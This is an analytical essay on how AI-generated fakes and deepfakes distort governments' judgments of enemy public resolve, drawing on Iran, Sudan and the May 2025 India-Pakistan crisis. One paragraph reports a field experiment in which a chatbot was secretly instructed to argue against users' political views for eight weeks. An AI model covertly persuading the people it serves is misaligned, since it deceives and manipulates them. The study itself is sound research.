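We can't infer what he believed from American intelligence assessments either. In February the National Intelligence Council concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, as Fortune reported. Days before the remarks, a source told Reuters that a "multitude" of intelligence reports found that the regime "retains control of the Iranian public" (Reuters' *‘Multitude’ of US intel reports* (2026)). Neither finding contradicts the view that most Iranians hated their leaders, because a government can control people who hate it. Trump said Iranians hadn't risen up because they were afraid, as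 the authorities had threatened to kill anyone who protested.

So he may have been right that Khamenei had little support but wrong that the rally was fake. Even a real rally would have been weak evidence of support, because the authorities help people attend. Low support for Khamenei also would not have shown that Iranians lacked resolve. None of the reporting connects the remark to a military or diplomatic decision.

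### Accepting weakness and dismissing strength

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. An observer who doubts a surprising crowd isn't necessarily doing this. In the example where fakes appear half the time, an observer who starts from even odds should give a crowd a one-in-three chance of being fake. That chance rises to 59% for an observer who starts out 90% sure that the public is irresolute, and falls to 15% for one who starts out 90% sure that it is resolved. An honest observer with a strong prior belief will therefore call more of the contrary evidence fake, often correctly.

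Reasoning becomes motivated when the observer changes the standard of proof to suit the conclusion. Suppose an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy is resolved sees one pro-war rally and one peace march, which are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. An observer who treats both alike stays at 50%. One who accepts the march at face value but discounts the rally as a possible fake divides the odds by 4 and multiplies them by only 1.5, ending at 27%. After three rallies and three marches, this second observer is at 5%, almost certain that the enemy is about to give in even though the evidence was balanced.

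Observers could make the opposite mistake, for instance if they feared being caught unprepared. But a government that has promised its voters a short war will probably welcome signs of enemy weariness more than signs of enemy resolve.

People of any politics can reason like this. After the military parade in Washington on 14 June 2025, some of Trump's opponents claimed that a Pentagon photograph of a large crowd was AI-generated. NewsGuard's *Liberals Wrongly Claim Large Crowd at Military Parade Was AI* compared the photograph with seven others taken from different angles and found crowds of similar size. The Associated Press did report that attendance seemed to fall far short of predictions, so these critics reasoned from a sound belief about turnout to a false conclusion about one photograph.

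A longer-lasting case comes from Sudan, where the army has since April 2023 been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Early in the war, the army's supporters claimed that Hemedti was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated or showed a double. Detection tools indicated that the footage was real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed 2025) cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports in which 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death. Only 52.6% of them believed it was real, and the rest did not or were unsure. Mohamed attributes this partly to motivated reasoning, since some Sudanese thought Hemedti deserved to die and others hoped his death would end the war. The survey could not separate motivated reasoning from honest confusion, because politicians had publicly said he was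 dead.

### Experiments on false denials

The main experiments on the liar's dividend are the five in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most experiments, some then read a false denial attributed to the politician and others read no response. One version of the denial said nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support the politician.

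Both denials raised support for the politician when used against written reports, by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, a small to medium effect for this kind of research. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The researchers tested each denial twice against video, and only one of the four tests showed a gain. The gain was 0.14 standard deviations, in November 2022, for the denial that blamed opponents.

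A gain in support does not prove that people thought the evidence was fake. Earlier experiments in the series found no clear change in belief. In the last one, which used only written reports, participants answered a more direct question about whether the politician "really said" the words, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 36%. It is also unclear whether mentioning misinformation adds much, because a plain denial did almost as well.

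The results also complicate the argument about motivated reasoning. Schiff and colleagues expected denials that blamed opponents to work mainly on supporters of the politician's own party. Those participants moved most, by 0.28 standard deviations, but supporters of the other party still moved by 0.17. People seem to give a denial some weight even when they don't want to believe it.

Video may have lost some of its protection since then. In a German-language study in early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Half then read a statement from the politician calling the video a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and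 3.01 after the apology. Those who read the claim were also more inclined to think the video was technically manipulated.

This effect is large, but much of it may come from the apology, which amounted to admitting to being drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only about a sixth of the difference came from the belief that someone had manipulated the video. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it cannot show how much the false claim would have helped compared with silence.

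Mohamed studied denials outside the laboratory by classifying the most-liked comments on two posts on X about Sudan. One post, from March 2024, contained an AI-generated recording in which the army's commander seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Among the reasons for distrust, 37% concerned the person who posted the recording and only 10.3% concerned AI. Some commenters believed the recording and defended the order.

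In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording of himself as AI-generated. Of 105 comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol and 1.9% expressed belief. Many commenters thought that AI could not yet imitate inside jokes and three people talking over one another, and one told him he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. AI tools have improved since 2023, so the argument about inside jokes would be less persuasive now.

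The comments suggest that a false denial does little to help a speaker the audience already distrusts. Similarly, an American president's claim about a Tehran rally would presumably persuade mostly people who already trusted him on Iran. The evidence from the comments is limited, because the people who write popular ones do not represent Sudanese people as a whole, and a hostile comment may express dislike of the speaker more than a judgment about the recording.

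Leaders often learn about an enemy public's mood from a written summary instead of the footage itself, and Schiff and colleagues found that false denials were most effective against written reports. They did not study briefings, but an adviser who wants to dismiss a rally may find it easier to cast doubt on a written account than on a video.

### How well people can tell

The naive observer in the calculation cannot recognise any fakes. Real viewers recognise some, but they also reject a good deal of genuine footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 participants judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated videos and were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They frequently mistook real videos of natural scenery for AI-generated ones.

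In a much larger study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 1,812 real and 16,038 generated clips of crisis events.

| Type of clip | Judged real | Uncertain | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| Generated | 33.9% | 5.8% | 60.3% |

We can use these figures to calculate how much an ordinary viewer's judgment would improve the estimate of resolve. In the earlier case where fakes appear half the time, and assuming the observer sees the fake only when no real crowd has formed, seeing a crowd in a clip justifies an estimate of 60% before anyone judges whether the clip is real. If a viewer as accurate as these reviewers judges it real, the estimate rises to 69%. If the viewer judges it generated, the estimate falls to 46%. With perfect detection, the estimates would be 80% and 20%.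 Looking closely at a clip therefore recovers some of the lost information, but less than half.

People outside an experiment may do worse, because nobody has told them to look for fakes. Generators are also improving. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which concerns false results in science, argues that generative AI breaks the link between looking convincing and being true, because developers optimise models to produce what a human judge finds plausible. In one experiment it cites, reviewers mistook about a third of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts for genuine ones.

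Poor image quality makes viewers suspicious. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), 126 of the 171 people who watched a blurred video said it had been digitally altered, compared with 22 of the 162 who watched a clearer version. Protesters filming at night while running from the police will probably get blurred footage, so a real protest could look more suspicious than a clean fake. But viewers can think a video has been altered and still mostly believe its message. The blurred video's average credibility was 5.8 out of 7, against 6.2 for the clearer one.

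General warnings to be sceptical might not help much. PsyPost describes a study of fabricated political stories in which participants identified the fake stories 76% to 78% of the time, but 33% of them also called a true story fake. A population that reacts this way would accept some fake crowds and reject some real ones.

Professionals can also accept fakes, especially from a supplier they trust. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe how AI-generated pictures of Iran from the photo agency SalamPix fooled several international news organisations, including their own employer, the German broadcaster DW. An intelligence analyst who collected the same pictures from several newspapers might have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

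### The case that the effects are small

Some researchers think misinformation changes few minds. False stories make up a small part of what most people read, readers make allowances for biased sources, and a single message competes with everything else a person knows. In 2020 experiments with 5,724 Americans, deepfake videos of politicians were no better at deceiving people than other kinds of fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

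The newest evidence for this view is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it, which shifted attitudes by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

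Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the chatbot having too few chances to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the secretly persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never saw a mention. Most propaganda experiments avoid this problem by making everyone watch the material. If the same applies to war, a fake crowd that changes opinions in a laboratory may do very little among people who scroll past it or never see it.

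Analysts who study an enemy country, by contrast, search for signs of its public mood, so a popular fake is likely to reach them. For them, the result after an open conversation may be the better guide to what happens once exposure is certain. But the comparison is loose, because a conversation with a chatbot that answers objections is a much stronger form of persuasion than a 15-second clip, and because Velez and colleagues measured what people wanted rather than what they believed about another population.

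People can also resist persuasion on issues where they hold no firm opinion. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans have no settled view on it, and the secret arguments still had little effect. Many people's views of a foreign public are probably just as unsettled.

Another reply is that an effect can last after people learn or suspect that a video is fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who doubted them, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. An image of weeping citizens might stay with a viewer in a similar way, although a fake crowd has no politician's reputation to damage. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler point out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers can miss such effects if they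 ask only whether a video is believable. Their experiment with 802 people also measured the false beliefs viewers took from a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a genuine video with a false context.

Small average effects can also hide large effects on a few people. If a clip persuades one person in a thousand, no survey will detect it, but it could still change the course of a war if that person has enough influence. This argument is logically sound but almost impossible to test, so it is a better basis for a warning than for a prediction. Given the field experiment, synthetic media alone are unlikely to change most people's estimate of an enemy public's resolve. The experiment doesn't show how they affect someone looking for evidence of what they already half believe.

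### What nobody has tested on officials

Almost all of these experiments used members of the public, and most concerned domestic politicians. In one of the few that dealt with a war, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026, *Beyond textual disinformation*) showed 982 people in the United States written and visual disinformation on topics including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. None of the experiments showed participants a fabricated crowd and then asked how long the enemy's people would hold out.

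Studies of what people believe about other groups come closer to that question but don't test fakes. In Takei and colleagues' survey, a single empty threat changed Americans' view of what a foreign public felt, but participants learned of the threat from the researchers and had no reason to doubt it. American foreign policy professionals misjudged even their own public's views, so expertise doesn't guarantee a good starting estimate.

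The experiments with members of Israel's parliament did not involve disputed footage either, so it is unknown whether officials would behave like the careful observer, the naive one or the one who doubts only bad news.

Officials can check a clip in ways the public cannot, and they have colleagues whose job is to question a report. But they also have more at stake than the survey participants in Schiff and colleagues' study, who could change their minds without anyone noticing and without risk to their careers. A minister who has argued for a war has a strong motive to believe that the enemy's people are tired of it, and an analyst who contradicts the minister may damage their own career.

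## How a wrong estimate leads to escalation

A government that wrongly thinks the enemy's people are close to giving up may demand more than the enemy will concede and cause a war that a smaller demand would have avoided. A government can also overestimate how hostile the enemy public is, conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. Even leaders who judge the enemy correctly may escalate if fakes have made their own voters too angry to accept a compromise.

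### Demanding too much

In the numerical example, state A can make a safe demand of 0.55 or a risky demand of 0.80. A resolved B would respond to the risky demand by going to war, which is worth 0.40 to A. The risky demand has the higher expected value for A if A believes there is more than a 37.5% chance that B's public is irresolute.

Suppose A initially puts the chance that B's public is irresolute at 30%. It plans to demand 0.55, which carries no risk of war. Then A's leaders see a video of a peace march in B's capital, which they think is twice as likely if B's public is irresolute than if it is resolute. Their odds that it is irresolute rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of about 46%. They now expect 0.58 from the larger demand, so they make it. But the video is AI-generated and is no evidence of what B's people feel. The chance that B's public is irresolute is still 30%, so the larger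 demand is worth only 0.52 on average, and the risk of war has risen from zero to 70%.

If B's public is resolved, B gains nothing from A's larger demand, because it gets 0.45 from either the war or the smaller settlement. If B's public is irresolute, the larger demand leaves B with 0.20 instead of 0.45. B's government therefore gains nothing by making its own people look tired. An investigator looking for the forger should probably start with A's side, including exiles and sympathisers who want A to press harder.

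The table shows how strong the false evidence must be to change A's demand.

| A's starting estimate that B's public is irresolute | How many times likelier the evidence must seem if B's public is irresolute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 35% | 1.1 |

If A's initial estimate is above 37.5%, A demands 0.80 with or without a fake peace march. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes the demand only if that estimate is between about 23% and 37.5%. A fake is therefore most dangerous when a government is already close to taking the risk, and outsiders rarely know how close it is.

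By the same arithmetic, a fake can prevent a war. If A's estimate starts at 45% and a fabricated pro-war rally halves the odds, the estimate falls to 29% and A makes the smaller demand. If B's public really is resolved, the fake has made A's estimate more accurate.

### Striking first

A hostile public in B can contribute to escalation if A's leaders take its anger as a sign that B will attack, believing that B's leaders either share the anger or can't resist it.

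Suppose, in another made-up example, that peace is worth 0.50 to A, a war that A starts is worth 0.40, and a war that B starts by surprise is worth 0.20. A should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three. A first puts that chance at 25%. It then sees fake footage of crowds in B's capital demanding war, which it considers twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not. Its estimate rises to 40%, and it strikes. If striking first were worth only 0.25 to A, the estimate would have to pass 83%, and A would still wait after seeing the footage. The danger thus depends heavily on how much an army gains by moving first, which depends more on military factors such as missiles and airfields than on public feeling.

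Officials sometimes react to invented threats. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, answered a fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by tweeting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false. The story was about a government's intentions, which are more directly alarming than a crowd's mood.

Some forgeries only provide an excuse to escalate. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes how SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station in 1939 and broadcast a message condemning Germany, to justify the invasion of Poland. It suggests that a deepfake could similarly "reveal" an enemy's plans to invade. Hitler knew the broadcast was staged. A government that knowingly uses fake footage of a hateful enemy crowd as an excuse is not acting on a wrong estimate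 either, so better intelligence would not stop it.

### When leaders cannot afford restraint

Suppose a fake clip shows people in the enemy's capital dancing after a bombing that killed children. Officials may know it is fake, but they still have to deal with voters who believe it.

In the numerical example, suppose A's leader would suffer a domestic penalty of 0.05 for settling at 0.55, which makes the settlement worth 0.50 to the leader. The larger demand is then the better choice once the chance that B's public is irresolute passes 25%, instead of 37.5%. A leader who puts that chance at 30% will therefore make the larger demand without having changed their estimate of the enemy. If the penalty is above 0.15, the leader prefers war to the settlement even when certain that B's public is resolved. This assumes that voters punish the leader for compromising but not for the war, which is more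 plausible in the first weeks of a war than in its third year.

This can happen even if the leader has made no threat, because publics care about national honour regardless, as Snyder and Borghard found. A leader can tell voters that the clip is fake, but that means defending the enemy's people during a war, and political rivals may exploit it.

### The Pakistani spokesman's deepfake

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 while fakes spread on both sides. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Drone and missile attacks followed, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. According to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan*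 (2025), the fighting killed around 70 people, and the two countries launched missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons.

On 8 May a video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. In *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*, the Indian fact-checker Alt News traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference, where the same journalists sat in the same order, wearing the same clothes. A detection tool rated the audio 99% AI-generated.

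The fake Chaudhry called the loss of the aircraft "an emotional blow", said that every household carries the burden of war and urged India to choose dialogue. An Indian official who believed the video could have concluded that Pakistan had little will to keep fighting and would give way under more pressure.

The Times of India, The Statesman and other Indian outlets reported the admission as real, then removed or rewrote their stories. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) found that the video's most popular post on X had 824,800 views by 14 May and no Community Note. Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation told Hogan (2025), in *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions*, that the lip movements were nearly perfect and that only the Urdu showed the video was fake, because the voice mispronounced words that Indians typically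 mispronounce. Dad believed the video had undermined Pakistani morale. But thousands of Indian accounts had shared it, so many of its viewers were probably Indian, and Dawn reported that Pakistan's state broadcaster had shared a screenshot to refute it.

There is no sign that the Indian government acted on the video. It had its own evidence about Pakistani aircraft, and the Pakistani military soon contradicted the fake. On 9 May the Pakistani military's spokesman rejected calls for de-escalation and said that the Indians "should take a hit".

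### Few fake crowds

*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) reports that old or unrelated footage was the most common form of misinformation on both sides. The AI fakes it describes include ones of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat and Indian soldiers surrendering, and a picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi that received 9.6 million views on X. It describes no invented crowds or celebrations. Timing may partly explain this. Google released Veo 3, a video generator that could also produce speech and chanting, ten days after the ceasefire, and AI-generated crowds circulated during the war between Israel and Iran the following month.

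People relabelled genuine footage to misrepresent public feeling. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) describes one video that was said to show Sikhs in the Indian city of Ludhiana chanting against India, when they were protesting against a bio-gas plant. Another used a safety drill at a railway station to suggest that Indians were frightened. An observer who believed both could have thought India was divided and nervous.

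False reports also produced some real displays of feeling. Indian news channels claimed that the Indian navy had attacked the port of Karachi, and some people in Karachi and Peshawar panicked. Hogan reports that once the panic had passed, residents posted videos of themselves drinking tea outside next to the Indian headlines. An analyst would have seen fear in the first few hours and defiance a little later, but neither reaction was good evidence of how Pakistanis would cope with months of bombing.

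### Pressure on the two governments

Khan and colleagues conclude that disinformation pressed decision-makers "into increasingly rigid postures". Their evidence is a collection of posts, which can't show what any decision-maker felt. The Indian government was also under pressure before the fighting began. It had used force after attacks in Kashmir in 2016 and 2019, so most observers expected it to do so again. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the debate after Pahalgam as one about the form and scale of India's response.

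The best evidence that false information increased the pressure to escalate concerns an official denial. Pakistan appears to have launched drones at India on the night of 7 May, but its military denied it. When India hit Pakistani air defences the next morning and called this a proportionate reply, many Pakistanis saw an unprovoked second attack. Because the government had hidden its retaliation, its restraint looked like weakness, and some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that it should already have hit back.

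India may also have underrated Pakistan's willingness to fight. India says it offered over a military hotline on 7 May to stop if Pakistan did not escalate. Pakistan had apparently shot down several Indian aircraft that day and could have treated those losses as a sufficient reply, but its leaders seem to have decided they were not enough. India's offer resembles a demand that A expects an irresolute opponent to accept. However, the resolve that mattered was mainly that of Pakistan's generals, and India made its choice before the deepfake appeared.

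*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. McClafferty found that the escalation was mostly deliberate and that each side chose to hit harder because it believed it could keep the fighting under control. The study also says that misinformation could accelerate escalation. Some interviewees said that the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to tell which sources were authentic. The interviewees were not the decision-makers, so their accounts don't establish what the decision-makers believed.

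### Why the fighting stopped

The United States at first kept its distance from the conflict, which Vice President JD Vance called "none of our business". On 9 May, after alarming intelligence reached Washington, Vance phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief and to both foreign ministries. The next morning Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, who was reportedly in a meeting and didn't take the call. They spoke about four hours later and agreed the ceasefire in a second call that afternoon.

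Pakistan thanked Washington for its help, while India insisted that the two countries had settled the matter themselves at Pakistan's request. Both governments told their people that they had won. India pointed to its strikes, and Pakistan to the Indian jets it said it had shot down.

Fakes may have made these claims of victory easier to believe. Pakistan's deputy prime minister shared a forged Daily Telegraph article that praised the Pakistani air force as "king of the skies", and Indians saw the false admission about the JF-17s. People who think their side has won are less likely to punish a leader for stopping, so a fake of the enemy's humiliation can make it easier to stop, the opposite of the effect of a fake of the enemy gloating. This is an inference, and McClafferty reports that there is no evidence that the victory stories decided the outcome.

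Fakes that inflate public expectations may cause trouble later. McClafferty's interviewees worried about commitment traps, in which leaders feel compelled to match or exceed what they did last time. Fakes continued to inflate expectations in both India and Pakistan after the ceasefire. In August 2025, according to Dawn, Pakistani users shared a deepfake in which India's army chief appeared to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes a cluster of X accounts, apparently based in Pakistan, that repeatedly targeted Indian commanders. Some of the accounts that amplified the cluster posed as Indians.

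The quick ending is also only limited evidence that the two governments can manage such crises. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* is sceptical of both sides' claims of careful control, because much of what they did looked improvised.

### Nuclear crises

The scholars Mark Bell and Julia McDonald sort nuclear crises into four types, based on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. McClafferty uses these four types.

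| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives for first use | Staircase | Firestorm |
| Weak incentives for first use | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |

In a brinkmanship crisis, neither side can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Instead, each accepts a growing risk that an accident or misunderstanding will start one, and the side more willing to run that risk prevails. False evidence about resolve could therefore do great harm, although in a crisis lasting hours, the leaders' nerve matters more than the public's endurance.

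McClafferty places the May 2025 crisis closest to the stability-instability type. Both governments thought nuclear weapons made all-out war unlikely, so they felt freer to fight below that level. Such a crisis stays limited only while leaders interpret each other's signals correctly and have time to think. Fakes can make leaders misread signals and leave them less time to think, even if neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

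The most dangerous moment came early on 10 May, when India hit the Nur Khan airbase, close to the headquarters of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A former Indian officer told McClafferty that the location was in a sense a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani leaders could have seen the strike as preparation to destroy their ability to order a nuclear launch. Reports spread that morning that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the nuclear command body, and the defence minister denied them within hours.

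A deepfake of an Indian commander announcing more strikes, or a report of damage to a nuclear site, would have been much more alarming at that point than a fake crowd in Delhi. Two days after the ceasefire, several X accounts claimed that radiation was leaking in Pakistan, and one circulated a forged government letter as proof. If they had made this claim while missiles were still flying, Pakistani officials could have checked their own facilities, but Indian and American officials would have found it harder to be sure whether it was true.

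### Private channels, weapons and distrust

Leaders can often ignore public displays because they have private channels. Rubio could speak to Pakistan's army chief whatever was on X. But private talks help less with judging public resolve, since a leader can say "our people will fight" on a secure line whether or not it is true. Private talks also don't protect a leader from voters who have seen a fake. Forgers can imitate the mediator as well. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* describes a clip, viewed more than 344,000 times on Facebook, in which Trump seems to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on civilians. American diplomats could tell both governments that it was false, but Indians who believed it might have trusted American mediation less.

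Capabilities and stakes may also matter more than displays of public feeling. Missiles, air defences and the fear of nuclear war explain most of what the two governments did in May 2025. The fighting lasted four days, too short for civilian endurance to become decisive, so the case is a poor test of what happens when a government underestimates that endurance. In a war that depends on civilians enduring years of conscription and blackouts, an error about public resolve has more time to affect decisions.

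Distrust can make leaders less cautious. Suppose A thinks B's public is equally likely to be resolved or irresolute, and then a real pro-war crowd gathers in B's capital. With the probabilities used earlier, if nobody makes fakes, A becomes 80% sure that the public is resolved, so it demands 0.55 and B concedes. If convincing fakes are common, A becomes only 60% sure. The remaining 40% chance that the public is irresolute is above the threshold for the larger demand, so A demands 0.80 and a resolved B goes to war. Nobody has deceived A, but the existence of fakes has made the real crowd too weak as evidence to deter it.

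Observers who distrust what they see fall back on what they already believed, which makes them cautious only if those beliefs favour caution. Byman, Gao and colleagues give a related example from Gabon, where the president appeared in a stilted video that may have been a deepfake or may have shown a sick man. Critics questioned whether he could still rule, and the military attempted a coup.

### Hotlines and joint denials

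A hotline is most useful against a fake that the other side can directly refute. One commander can tell another that an order to attack is false or that an explosion was an accident. But the caller can lie, and McClafferty notes that India and Pakistan did not use their hotline in some earlier crises because each feared deception. Accounts differ on how much they used it in 2025. The Independent describes the commanders' conversation on 10 May as their first since hostilities began, but India says it sent a message over the line on 7 May. The hotline gave political leaders a way to arrange a ceasefire only once they wanted one.

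Governments can also deny fakes publicly. During the fighting, India's Press Information Bureau refuted false claims, including one that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot and a WhatsApp message that said cash machines would close for two or three days. Such denials can calm a government's own citizens but are less persuasive to the enemy.

A joint denial could be more believable than one from the accused country alone. If a fake showed Pakistanis celebrating the Pahalgam killings, Indians would have little reason to trust a denial from Islamabad but more reason to trust one from their own army, which gains nothing by defending Pakistanis. The two militaries could agree in advance to exchange suspicious clips over the hotline and announce within an hour or so which ones both consider false. They would probably agree most easily on fakes that neither wants to act on.

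Persuading either side to stop using a fake that helps it would be harder. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an Indian account that told its followers to amplify damaging news about Pakistan, true or false, and "let panic spread across the border". A government that corrected such supporters during a crisis would risk looking disloyal to its own side.

### Governments and leaders that use fakes

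In *Government Use of Deepfakes* (CSIS, March 2024), Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian advise democratic governments generally not to use deepfakes, because discovery would damage their credibility. They allow that rare cases may deserve serious consideration, and say officials should weigh how likely the deepfake is to work, its audience, its target and goal, the possible harms, the law, and whether anyone could trace it back. In their 2023 paper, Byman, Gao and colleagues propose a formal review of such decisions, modelled on how American agencies decide whether to disclose or exploit a newly discovered software flaw. They also suggest an international code of conduct, and say that democracies should not use deepfakes to undermine popular support in another country.

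A resolved state benefits from restraint in using synthetic media, because it needs the enemy to believe that footage of its real crowds is genuine. But an internal review is secret, so the enemy can't verify that it has stopped anything. Investigators think an Israeli agency or its contractor most likely ran the PRISONBREAK network, which suggests that democracies will not always hold back.

A review process also does nothing about leaders who post fakes under their own names. On 30 August 2026 President Trump posted an AI-generated video of bombings and said it showed what was happening on Kharg Island, which had handled 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war. American forces had attacked Iran's Larak Island that evening, not Kharg. Walker (2026) reports in *Trump Shares AI Video* that the Department of Defense corrected the claim the next day, and that it wasn't clear whether Trump thought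 the video was real.

Iran's government could find out with a phone call whether its main oil terminal was burning. Ordinary Iranians could not check so quickly, and if they believed Trump, they had reason to demand a harsher response than the real strikes warranted. Iranian media reported attacks on American bases in Jordan in response to the strikes, but there is no sign that the video influenced the attacks.

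Five weeks earlier, amid reports of a pause in American escalation, Trump had shared AI images that included an air attack on Kharg, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Pushes 'Trump 2028' With AI War Art* (2026). Because the images appeared alongside slogans about the 2028 election, Iranian officials could have taken them for a threat or for campaign material. If Trump ordered an attack on Kharg and announced it on the same account, foreign governments would have to confirm it elsewhere before deciding how to respond.

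## How a wrong estimate delays or distorts the end of a war

According to Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000), nearly all wars end because the governments agree to stop, although both could go on fighting. A government that thinks the enemy's people are about to give up has reason to delay that agreement, or to insist on terms the enemy will refuse.

### How fighting brings expectations together

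The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states disagree about their relative power and expect to gain too much from fighting to accept a deal. In his account, combat corrects these expectations and makes a deal possible. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev summarised this argument in a book review and had earlier built a formal model of how such learning works.

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which two states take turns proposing how to divide a prize. Whenever one rejects an offer, they fight a battle over one of several military objectives, and a state that loses all of them loses the whole prize. State A does not know whether B's army is weak, moderately strong or very strong. It learns about B's strength from the battles, which neither side can fake, and from B's offers and refusals, which may be bluffs.

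A starts with an offer that only a weak B would accept. A moderately strong B refuses and makes a reasonable counteroffer, while a very strong B demands more than A will give and fights another battle to prove its strength. A then makes an offer that any B would accept. The exact timing is only an illustration, because in 2006 Slantchev corrected the proposition containing this sequence after finding a mistake in the calculation of A's beliefs.

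In the model, offers and refusals are more informative than battles, because a defeat may be bad luck, while a state chooses to refuse an offer, and refusing hurts a weak state more than a strong one. Fighting stops being useful once both sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, which Slantchev calls the principle of convergence. Neither side has to believe that it will lose. If both think state A has a 60% chance of eventual victory, they can settle on terms that reflect those odds.

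In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, Filson and Werner (2007) extend their 2002 model. As Slantchev describes the earlier version, only the uninformed state makes offers, and each battle uses up some of both sides' limited resources. The uninformed state still learns from a refusal, so it improves its offer.

Alex Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) uses data on when each participant in interstate wars lost its soldiers. It concludes that settlement is more likely after more extensive fighting, but not after short bursts of intense fighting, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results have deteriorated. Weisiger's *Logics of War* combines statistics on two centuries of wars with nine case studies, and concludes that leaders who expect an easy victory usually learn quickly that they were wrong, with fairly few casualties.

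This suggests that many wrong estimates do not last long. But learning can also raise the risk of war for a while. Fey, of the University of Rochester, shows that this risk can be higher after a limited number of noisy signals about strength than with no signals. A government that becomes more hopeful also raises its demands.

### Why endurance is slower to judge

Battles provide evidence of military strength from the first day. Suppose A wins 60% of battles if B's army is weak and 40% if it is strong. A victory is then 1.5 times as likely against a weak army as against a strong one, and the reverse is true of a defeat.

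The limit of the hardship a population will tolerate may stay hidden until it is reached. Suppose B's public will force its government to settle after either 30 or 100 weeks of war, and A doesn't know which. B would still be fighting in week 20 in either case, so A can't tell them apart by whether B fights on. By week 31 it can, because B will have settled if the limit was 30 weeks. Until then A has to rely on indirect signs such as protests, polls and desertions, some of which are easy to fake.

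In Slantchev's model, one state is unsure how well the other fights but knows how willing it is to bear costs, so the model doesn't directly cover misjudged public resolve. Refusing a good offer might still be evidence that a state's public can endure more war, because another month of fighting is harder on a public near its limit. But leaders make that decision, and those who can ignore their public may refuse even when it is near its limit.

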